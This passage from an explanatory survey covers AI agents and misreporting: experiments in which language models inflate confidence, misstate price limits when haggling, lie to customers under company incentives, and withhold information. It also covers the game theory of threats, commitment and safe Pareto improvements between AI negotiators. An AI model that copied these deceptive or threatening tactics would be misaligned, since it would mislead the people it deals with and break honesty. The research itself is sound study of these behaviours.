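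The guarantee also assumes that agents don't collude. Suppose the four highest estimates are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and one company runs the agents at 0.6 and 0.5. With honest reports, the agent at 0.6 takes the second place and pays 0.5. If the company's other agent reports 0.3 instead, the charge falls to 0.3. The company saves 0.2 and loses only 0.04 in accuracy. A platform that checked only for exaggeration would miss this lie, because it is an understatement.

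Rare audits make the payments erratic. If the platform audits a tenth of contributions, more than half of all rounds have no audit, and the variance of payments is 15 to 30 times what it would be with full auditing. Honesty still gives agents a higher average payoff, but the proof assumes that agents care only about the average. Zhou and colleagues also leave open whether the platform can cover its payments, and whether agents would make their contributions look better instead of inflating their confidence.

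The experiments provide little evidence of how agents would respond to either scheme unaided. In the tests of both schemes, the models could see their first estimates and look up the payoff of each report, so they mainly had to find the best row in a table. Four of the six agents also ran on small models. Stronger models might recognize without a tool that honesty is the best strategy under these schemes, but they might also be quicker to notice when a penalty is too weak to deter overstatement.

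### Relying on reputation

If a platform can't charge agents, the prospect of future work might keep them honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides in each of two rounds whether to give an agent a task. The agent earns a fee each time it is given the task. At first, the user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is.

They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A user who expected every report to be honest would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

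Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. On real maths questions, the model had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence was 0.096 above its accuracy without any incentive, and the game doubled the gap to 0.192.

Users could not fully protect themselves by being sceptical. Arghal and colleagues calculated that 71 percent of the harm to a trusting user would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent misreported. A user can discount a high figure, but can't tell a good task from a bad one if the agent reports the same figure for both.

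### When models report honestly

Language models misreport under some allocation procedures but not all. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for job seekers, students or parents. Five agents each ranked five employers, schools or nurseries, and a fixed procedure then matched the two sides. Every agent knew everyone's true preferences, which made beneficial lies as easy as possible to find. The researchers ran each combination of procedure, scenario, preferences and model 100 times.

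Under random serial dictatorship, participants choose in a random order, so a false ranking can't help them. The agents' rankings were truthful 99 to 100 percent of the time. Deferred acceptance lets an employer hold an application provisionally and drop it if a better one arrives. It also gives applicants no reason to lie, and the agents were again nearly always truthful in most settings. In an earlier experiment, people were truthful about 55 percent of the time under deferred acceptance. With two sets of preferences from that experiment, the agents averaged 95 percent.

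The Boston procedure, once used by that city's public schools, makes every acceptance final. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so listing the safer school first can be better. Agents misreported far more often under this rule, and many that misreported got a better match.

Some misreporting did not follow the incentives. False rankings can't help under top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which participants in effect swap their priorities, but Gemini's rankings were truthful only about 70 to 90 percent of the time in most settings. Under a variant of deferred acceptance that occasionally rewards lying, misreporting often left the agent worse off. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy.

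Matching procedures can get honest rankings without audits or payments because participants have different preferences. A student, for example, gains by making clear which school they prefer. The six agents competing for two places all gain from being selected, whatever their estimates. Any rule that favours higher figures therefore gives every agent a reason to report a higher figure. A platform that neither checks the reports nor charges for them can remove this incentive only by ignoring the reports, for instance by drawing lots.

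The models' training may also have helped them. In their reasoning, some agents named the matching procedure, deferred acceptance, and its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. Economists have written about deferred acceptance for decades, but a newly designed payment scheme has no such literature, so an agent would have to work out from the rules alone that honesty is the best strategy.

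## AI agents that misstate their limits when haggling

An agent haggling over a price can misstate its limit, which is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. Suppose a seller can sell a bag of rice elsewhere for 1 and a buyer can buy one elsewhere for 2. Any price in between leaves both better off, and splitting the gain equally gives a price of 1.50. If the seller convinces the buyer that its limit is 1.40, an equal split gives 1.70. Each unit of exaggeration gains the seller half a unit, as under the contested-garment rule, until the stated limit exceeds the buyer's and there is no deal.

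The seller in this example lies about its disagreement point. It does not claim that anyone owes it 1.40.

### Buyers and sellers with private limits

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. As soon as the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If that never happened, neither gained anything.

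Each of five models played both buyer and seller in negotiations against itself, with 80 trials in each of four conditions. In these conditions, both agents were given both limits, only the seller was given both, only the buyer was given both, or each agent was given only its own. An agent that wasn't given the other's limit was given the range it came from. The buyer's range was always above the seller's, so a profitable deal always existed. The prompts did not tell the agents to deceive.

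GPT-5.2 then read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie about the limit scored 0, a misleading claim scored 1, and keeping quiet scored 2.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 played a bread seller who could accept as little as $1.32, and the buyer could pay up to $2.64. The buyer opened at $1.50, and the seller replied that this "barely covers the flour and time". In the fourth round the seller wrote, "I can't go below $2.30", and they agreed on $2.30. A price of $1.98 would have split the gains equally.

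The table covers the trials in which only one side knew both limits. Each share is a fraction of the total gain available, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
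| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agents were misleading on average, and they still got less than half in every case.

The honesty scores are better for comparing agents than for measuring how often they lied. GLM 5.2, a model from another developer, rescored every trial and ranked the experiments almost identically. But on a sample of 640 trials, GPT-5.2 scored sellers as lying outright 3 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GLM 5.2 and 25 percent for Claude Fable 5. One of the three researchers scored 20 trials by hand and was stricter than all three models. These ratings matched GPT-5.2's exactly only 27 percent of the time. The agents may therefore have been less honest than the table suggests.

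### Why knowing more did not pay

Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side takes most of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the offers to explain why the opposite happened.

Suppose a buyer of rice would pay up to $2.50 and the seller's limit is $1.70. A buyer who knows the seller's limit typically opens at about $1.80, just inside the range where a deal is possible. A buyer who knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 typically opens at about $1.38, which the seller could never accept. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the seller's true limit in 66 percent of trials, and uninformed sellers opened beyond the buyer's in 71 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides had full information. The uninformed agents later conceded more, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead, much as if they had committed to a tough position.

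The informed agents made slightly softer opening offers than when both sides were informed, and they conceded more. Their final offers were worse for themselves by 13 percent of the available gain when they were sellers and 21 percent when they were buyers.

There was no group of honest informed agents for comparison, so this does not show that lying loses money. The closest thing to a test is a version in which GPT-5.2 agents could exchange prices but not messages. Without messages, the informed seller's price improved by about 8 percent of the available gain, and the informed buyer's price did not change significantly. Misleading messages therefore brought the informed side no visible benefit, although this version also removed the other side's messages.

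### Training an agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it only for its share of the gain. They used two training methods and compared the results with those from the model before this training.

As a buyer, the trained model moved the price in its favour by about 45 percent of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. As a seller, it moved the price by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained seller also closed fewer deals.

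When the same trained model played both sides, more negotiations failed. In one condition, the two sides' combined gain fell from 90 to 83 percent of what was available. Either side can gain by switching to a more aggressive agent if the other doesn't, but when both switch, they miss deals that would have helped them both.

Messages mattered more after training. Without them, the trained buyer's price advantage disappeared. One trained seller still got high prices, but the share of negotiations it closed fell from 63 to 2.5 percent.

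Part of the fall in measured honesty may reflect more aggressive pricing rather than false statements. In one trial, a trained seller of salt opened at $7.00 and proposed to "discuss a mutually agreeable deal". The buyer's limit was $6.17, they traded at $6.50, and the judge scored the seller 0. The message was bland, so the low score came from the price. The training result comes from a single small model, though the price effects went in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000.

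### An exaggeration that a listener can undo

An exaggeration does no harm if the listener knows its size. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had models play an adviser who sees a number between 0 and 1 and reports it to a listener. The listener wants their action to match the true number, but the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$.

Economic theory predicts that the adviser will be vague. If $b$ is 0.12, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26, because the listener would not believe anything more precise. The eight models instead mostly reported the true number plus $b$, so a true value of 0.50 became 0.62. With $b$ at 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

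The listener was a statistical program that had learned how each model's reports related to the truth, so it could subtract the offset and the report did no harm. A listener who took the same report at face value would have acted on 0.62, the result the adviser wanted, making the report the most profitable lie available.

Buyers in the haggling experiment were closer to the second kind of listener, because they could not see how much a seller was overstating its limit and had no record of its earlier deals to learn from. GPT-5.2 scored the uninformed agents as somewhat trusting on average.

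Vagueness would not have helped an adviser against the statistical listener, either. An adviser's loss is the squared distance between the action it wants and the action it gets. With $b$ at 0.12, that loss is $0.12^2$, or about 0.014, under full disclosure and about 0.050 if the adviser reveals only the interval. Four of the models could often state the correct intervals when told how many there were, so they had some of the skill that strategic vagueness requires. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether models would use that skill where vagueness would help them.

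### The weight of the first offer

A party can also gain by opening high without saying anything false. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents, each with its own private priorities, negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

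In this experiment, information also didn't reliably help the side that had it. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's payoff rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from walking away to the ideal deal, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the lists, but sellers used them to give buyers what they wanted and got little in return. For example, the average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up their preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

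*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) finds the same dependence on the first proposal in the frontier models of the time. Their opening prices also tended to be familiar-looking figures, regardless of the seller's cost. A rule that punished false statements would not remove this advantage, because an asking price isn't a statement of fact.

Tough haggling can reduce the gain from a deal even when the agents reach one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between agents, and 98.9 percent ended in agreement. But the negotiations took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay lost the agents 21 to 34 percent of the greatest possible gain.

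### What newer models do with the other side's limit

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price, and the last message could only be an acceptance or a rejection.

When both agents knew both limits, the split in short negotiations depended heavily on who moved first. With only one offer allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97 percent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it. With up to six messages, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol divided the gain much more evenly, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 99 percent when they started and 17 percent when they didn't. An informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent, so the odd result from the earlier experiment also occurs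 with newer models and when agents take turns.

Revealing the limits did not stop agents from asking for too much. In a market with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price and could not revise it. When the agents knew everyone's exact limits rather than only how those limits ranked, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less with most models, so profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 64 percent of the possible gains, compared with 95 percent when they knew only the ranking. Excessive demands can also prevent a deal in the divide-the-dollar game.

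### Arguments from need and from rights

None of these buyers and sellers is owed anything. A claim of entitlement rests on something outside the negotiation, such as a debt, a need or work already done, and AI agents sometimes argue this way. In a trade of goods that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share from 27 to 93 percent. The appeal to fairness failed because the other agent objected, and the two reached a more even deal.

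Agents may also propose an equal split to avoid finding out who needs what. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents with different projects asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, another division would have given them a better joint result.

Need plays a larger part in *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), in which five coding agents with separate tasks and deadlines had to share one machine. They bid credits for time on it, gave reasons for their place in the queue and could message each other privately. Although their instructions made bids the main criterion, the agents also appealed to deadlines, past favours and precedent. In runs with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they invoked the rule that the earliest deadline goes first in about 30 percent of rounds, compared with 3 percent in runs with Claude Opus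 5.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, arguments about deadlines could outweigh money. One agent bid 300 credits, more than its rival, but let the rival go first, citing a "deadline-safety principle". Each agent's remaining time was private, so a rival could have invented an urgent deadline without penalty. Some agents argued that they should go first because their deadline had passed, although they could then no longer use the machine. The researchers classified the arguments by type, not by whether they were true, so the experiment shows that false claims of urgency could work, but not how often agents tried them.

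AI agents may be more likely to make false claims when they are short of stock. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated trade between agents and found that the odds of a judge model classing a message as misaligned were 58 percent higher when the sender was low on stock. The effect was weaker with other judges, and the agents may have skipped checking their facts rather than lied to get supplies.

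*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to testing entitlements. It puts 18 models in the role of a company's customer-service agent. Before each conversation, the model has to show that it knows what the customer is owed, and is then told that the company would profit from a different outcome. Some models rarely lied under this pressure alone, while others lied in several of the eight kinds of business tested. In seven of these, the company profits if the model denies the customer something they are owed, such as a refund. In the eighth, debt collection, it profits if the model demands money the customer doesn't owe, which is an inflated claim in the usual sense.

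Training on rewards that favoured the business did not measurably increase lying in this benchmark, unlike profit training in the haggling experiment. But the benchmark counts a lie only if the judge can quote a false statement, whereas misleading statements also lower the haggling score. Counting false statements can miss deception by omission. In a resource-gathering simulation in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, agents sent no deceptive message in 61 to 93 percent of the rounds in which they planned to deceive, because they withheld information instead.

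The customers could also check the agents' claims against the policy and their own records. A direct test of the estate game would give one agent a private record of a debt of 80 and another a private record of 40, let each claim any amount from an estate of 100, and compare the claims with the records. None of these experiments does this. They make it likely that some agents would overclaim, particularly after training for profit, but the haggling results are a poor guide to how much an overclaim would earn, because a division rule pays out on a claim whether or not the other side believes it.

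## How bargaining rules reward threats

The haggling agents lied about their disagreement points, meaning what each would get without a deal. A party can also change the disagreement point itself by committing to an act that would hurt the other side if the talks fail. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his bargaining theory to cover such threats.

### A threat worth 20

Suppose A and B can split 100, and each gets 0 if they don't agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. When they are dividing money, this means equal gains, so each gets 50.

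Now A commits to an act that would leave A at −10 and B at −50 if the talks fail. Failure would cost the two together 160 compared with agreement, because their total would be −60 instead of 100. Each gains half of that 160 by agreeing, so A ends up with 70 and B with 30. With $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the disagreement payoffs, A's share is

$$x_A = \frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

A gains half a unit from B for every unit by which the threat would hurt B more than it would hurt A. Threatening an act that would leave each of them 50 worse off would gain A nothing.

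B can threaten too. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's model as a two-stage game. Both parties first choose their threats independently, and the Nash solution then divides the gains over the resulting disagreement point. Suppose B has an act that would harm A by 50 and B by 20, and that the harms add up if both parties carry out their threats.

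| Who threatens | A and B if talks fail | A and B if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Only A | −10 / −50 | 70 / 30 |
| Only B | −50 / −20 | 35 / 65 |
| Both | −60 / −70 | 55 / 45 |

Each party does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. Their gains largely cancel out, but they would now lose a combined 230 if negotiations broke down. In the model this never happens, because the parties always agree.

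Other bargaining rules reward the same threat less. Under Chun and Thomson's proportional solution, if both claim 100, A's threat raises A's share from 50 to only 57.7, because it also widens the gap between B's disagreement payoff and B's claim, and B's gain is proportional to that gap. The rules for dividing an estate do not use the disagreement point, so under them a threat helps A only if it frightens B into claiming less.

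### What a threat needs

For the threat to work, A must be able to do the harm, and B must believe that A would do it. The second condition is harder to meet. Once the talks have failed, carrying out the threat leaves A 10 worse off and gains A nothing, so B may expect A to walk away. In his model, Nash assumes that A is committed to carrying out the threat.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the ways of binding oneself into three groups: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A threat is also easier to believe if the harm has already begun. Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model covers parties who affect each other while they negotiate, such as two countries discussing a pollution treaty. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never gives way, and a rational player can imitate one. A player can guarantee itself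 almost the share that Nash's theory gives it by demanding that share and carrying out the threat Nash recommends until the other side concedes. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated setting like this than in Nash's original one.

For a threat to work, B also has to be willing to give in. Suppose A demands 70 and will carry out the threat if B refuses. Compared with an equal split, A gains 20 if B gives in and loses 60 if B refuses. The threat benefits A on average only if B gives in more than three times out of four.

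A counterthreat makes a threat less favorable to the person making it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing such conflicts, describes a case in which Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500. If Bob is certain to retaliate with a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob's loss falls from 20 times Alice's to 4.4 times.

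The essay distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing what a party proposes to do with what it would have done by default. That default can be hard to establish, as it was with Iraq's warning that it might leave OPEC.

### Why threats are sometimes carried out

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have, so it usually means somebody miscalculated. A may overestimate how readily B gives in, or B may mistake a real commitment for a bluff. If a bluffing A would settle for 50, B does better on average by refusing A's demand for 70 whenever B thinks the chance that A is serious is below 20 percent. If B puts that chance at 15 percent and refuses, but A turns out to be serious, B ends up at −50.

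Highly capable agents don't necessarily avoid this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that two such agents can start from different but reasonable beliefs about each other, and that neither has a uniquely correct way to choose those beliefs. They can also hold different standards of fairness. An agent that has committed to rejecting unfair offers, so that others won't exploit it, may reject an offer that the other side thought generous.

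Conflict can also follow when both sides commit before either sees what the other has done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. Adding "unless you have already committed" to the demand might not help, because an opponent who saw that clause could exploit it by demanding more. The outcome also depends on whether the parties can back down. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta studies players who can abandon an incompatible demand at a cost, and finds no disagreement in equilibrium when both face the same uncertain cost.

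Unless A is making a mistake when it carries out a threat, its only reason for doing so is reputation. Following through leaves A 10 worse off than walking away, but A gains 20 if even one later victim gives in because of it. Carrying out the threat may also drive away people who would otherwise have traded with A. *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that the effect on reputation is usually bad for the threatener, though a mafia is an obvious exception.

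### Commitment by AI agents

A government can announce that it will retaliate, but nobody can inspect its resolve. Advanced AI agents might become able to prove what they will do, for instance by handing the negotiation to a program whose instructions the other side can audit. DiGiovanni bases a model on this possibility in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026).

Each agent in the model eventually commits to a program that determines what it demands and what it does if bargaining fails. These choices can depend on the other agent's program. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight over any disagreement. Bargaining itself begins once each agent knows the other's program.

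Much of the contest takes place before then. An agent can commit to part of its strategy, such as never taking less than half, and leave the rest for later. Meanwhile, it can think or improve its ability to commit. It can also refuse to learn what the other agent has committed to. A threat is useless against an agent that doesn't receive it, so B might block incoming messages until its own commitments are ready. This is dangerous if A is doing the same.

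The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so B can't mistake a real commitment for a bluff. Neither agent can gain by misstating its limit, as the haggling agents tried to do. Because there are only two agents, reputation doesn't affect the outcome. The agents can still make incompatible commitments, because they don't know each other's choices in advance and DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they reach an equilibrium.

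DiGiovanni accepts that real AI negotiators will have private information but doesn't expect this to change the case for the most promising remedies. Private information probably does make breakdowns more common than they are in the model, since it adds ways to misjudge the other side.

It is also unclear whether better commitment favours the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The target might never give in, so that the threatener doesn't bother making a threat, or the threatener might always follow through, so that the target gives in. Being the better predictor may even be a handicap, because the other side can make commitments knowing that the predictor will see them.

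### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence is a policy of never paying. If A knows that B will refuse, a threat can only cost A money. The United States publicly follows such a policy towards terrorists who demand ransom.

The serious objection to B's policy is that A can also commit to carrying out the threat regardless, or may not believe in the policy. B then gets −50 instead of the 30 that giving in would have brought.

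Defenders can reply that B loses more by giving in than the present demand, because giving in invites other threats. In the example, refusing leaves B 80 worse off once, while every later threat it deters saves B 20, so B comes out ahead if refusing prevents more than four. B can make the threat unprofitable on average by refusing only slightly more than a quarter of the time, which is enough provided that A knows this and cares about the average. The reply is weaker when the threatened harm is so large that B might not recover from it, since there may be no later threats to deter.

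### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to assume that threats will occur and try to make them harmless. B gives its AI agent an extra goal, such as keeping some worthless token intact, and the agent bargains as if losing the token were as bad as the harm that A could really do. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

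A needs a reason to threaten the token. Suppose A would lose 9 by destroying it, instead of the 10 it would lose by carrying out the original threat, and B's agent treats the token's loss as a loss of 50. A then gets 70.5 under Nash's solution, slightly more than with the original threat, so it prefers to threaten the token. If the talks fail, A loses 9 and B has not actually lost anything, so breakdown leaves the two worse off by 109 in total instead of 160. The surrogate goal protects B only if A carries out the threat, and doesn't win back the 20 that the threat took from B.

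But B now has less to fear from a breakdown, so it may instruct its agent to be tougher. A would anticipate this and go back to threatening what B really cares about. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured.

The proposed answer is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decision, and then leave those decisions to the agent that has it. That agent really minds losing the token, so it has no reason to become reckless. A would have to be able to verify the change of goal, and B's developers would have to allow it. A general ban on AI systems changing their own values, though it sounds sensible, could rule it out.

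### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can adopt it without first agreeing on who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can send the army to demand the desert or keep the army back to defend existing territory. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to demand the desert or yield it without using the army, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were a war.

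| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs they are told to assume | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 / −3 | −3 / −3 | 1 / 1 |
| One demands, one yields | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Both yield | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The new game differs from the old one only in the consequence of a clash. It looks the same to the representatives, so they should play it the same way. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise either could gain by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour.

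This example relies on the countries having a peaceful version of every move. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that side payments make safe Pareto improvements available in more games. The players first agree what to do, and who pays whom, for each combination of otherwise meaningless labels. Each player then chooses a label. In one game, a clash gives each player a payoff of −9, and the best either normally gets is 5. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash gives each player −2 on average. In randomly generated games, side payments produced improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger.

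The main difficulty is that many such improvements may exist, and the parties may prefer different ones. For instance, two countries might agree to replace a war with a lottery but disagree about the odds. They would then face the original bargaining problem again, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer. It studies programs that can read each other's code. Each program bargains as it would have anyway, and if the demands clash, it looks for a better outcome that both accept. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to improve on a clash at least up to the point where everyone gets the minimum they could get in any efficient deal. When A and B split 100, that minimum is 0 for each.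 A clash would therefore leave them at 0 and 0 instead of −10 and −50, although they would still lose the 100. A can offer this without encouraging B to hold out for it, because B would get no more than by conceding everything.

The guarantee depends on B not bargaining harder against an opponent that offers a fallback. DiGiovanni acknowledges in the agenda that the published program makes the offer unconditionally, which gives B an incentive to bargain harder. Making the offer only to opponents who don't raise their demands would remove that incentive. DiGiovanni thinks this fix is straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

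## Whether rewarding inflated claims is worse than rewarding threats

A party can gain by making threats under Nash's solution, but not by inflating its claim, because claims don't affect the division. The reverse is true under the rules for dividing an estate. A legislature, or a company setting up AI negotiators, may therefore have to accept more of one problem to get less of the other. The choice depends partly on how much a party can gain from each tactic under the rule that rewards it.

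### What a lie and a threat each earn

Suppose A and B are each entitled to 60 out of 100, and both claim 60. All four rules in the table then give them 50 each. A could inflate its claim to 100. It could also make the threat from the earlier example, which would leave A at −10 and B at −50 if the talks failed. The table shows how much A would gain if B stayed honest and made no threat.

| Rule | Threat only | Inflated claim only | Both |
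|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash's solution, with no award above a claim | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Proportional solution | 2.2 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 20 | 20 |

(The last column is the same in every row only because A inflates its claim by 40 and the threat would hurt B by 40 more than it would hurt A.)

Under the proportional solution, honest claims reduce the threat's effect. The threat puts A's disagreement payoff 70 below its claim and B's 110 below. Agreement is worth 160 more in total than a breakdown, which covers eight ninths of each gap, so A gets 52.2 and B gets 47.8.

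The damping weakens as claims grow. If both parties claim the same amount $c$, the threat gains A

$$20 \cdot \frac{c-50}{c+30}$$

A's gain from the threat is 7.7 if both claim 100 and 18.4 if both claim 1,000. As the claims grow without limit, the gain approaches the 20 that A would get under Nash's solution. Chun and Thomson's original model doesn't allow claims above the most a party could receive, so the gain would stop at 7.7. Albizuri and colleagues drop that restriction. Auditing or capping claims therefore also makes threats less profitable, which gives an arbitrator who uses this rule a second reason to do it.

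A smaller gain also makes a threat a worse gamble. Under the proportional solution with honest claims, A gains 2.2 if B gives in and loses 60 if B refuses. For A to gain from the threat on average, B would have to give in more than 27 times out of 28, compared with three times out of four under Nash's solution.

B can even defend itself against A's threat by inflating its claim from 60 to 66.7, which gets it 50 again. But A can respond by inflating its own claim, and if both claims go up to 100, A is ahead by 7.7.

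These figures illustrate one case and do not prove a general result. They cover only what A gains if the two sides agree. If A carries out the threat, the parties end up 160 worse off than they would with a deal, whichever of the four rules applies.

### Why inflation may be the smaller problem

Successful false claims and successful threats both move money from one party to another. They differ most when they fail. A court that discovers a false claim can reject the false part and award the rest. If the target of a threat refuses the demand, the person who made the threat has to back down or do the damage.

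False claims are also easier to limit. Nobody can lose more to a false claim than their share of the estate, and a court can refuse to hear claims above a certain size. But the harm someone threatens can be many times larger than the estate. If A could credibly threaten to make B lose 500, while losing 10 itself, Nash's solution would give A all of the 100 they were dividing.

When everyone lies, the lies can cancel out without reducing the estate, as in the game that Ashlagi and colleagues study, where the parties end up with equal shares. Mutual threats also largely cancel out, but in the earlier example they raised the cost of a breakdown from 100 to 230.

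Rewarding threats also gives people a reason to acquire the means to do harm, which remain dangerous after the dispute ends. Rewarding claims can cause waste too, as when oil producers drill wells to qualify for a larger quota, but the idle wells can't be used as weapons.

All of this assumes that someone can check the claims and enforce a decision. Without such an authority, excessive demands can destroy value, as when AI traders missed profitable deals by asking for too much.

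### Why it may be the larger problem

Few people can make a frightening and believable threat, but someone making a false claim may only have to fill in a form. Copying a false claim is also more rewarding than copying a threat, because a second claimant may collect a second share, while a second agent that threatens to delete the same database adds nothing to the threat.

Defending against false claims is also harder on honest people. B can refuse to pay anyone who threatens it without turning away anyone entitled to the money, but a court that refused every claim would turn away all the real creditors. The court therefore has to separate true claims from false ones, and honest claimants bear part of that burden in every case. A threat, by contrast, destroys something only if it fails and the threatener carries it out.

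This is a good argument about how often each problem occurs, and that may be enough to decide the question for most everyday disputes. An insurer loses far more to padded claims than to customers who threaten arson. But a rare event can still account for most of the total harm if it is destructive enough, and a war can do more damage than many years of padded claims.

### Lies that lead to a fight

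Political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that inflated claims and threats are separate problems. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), he asks why states fight when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing to whatever division they expect it to produce.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 30. If each is certain of winning, each expects 80, and no division can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

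Overconfidence of this kind is not a full explanation. Rational leaders would realise that the other side has secrets too, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that each side has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or willingness to fight, so the other can't rely on what it says.

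A small example shows how this can cause a war. A and B again dispute 100 with even odds. A war would cost A 5. It would cost B either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B will therefore accept no less than 40 if its cost is 10, and no less than 20 if its cost is 30. If A offers 40, B always accepts and A keeps 60. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 half the time and gets 45 from a war the other half, which averages 62.5. A does better by making the lower offer and risking a war.

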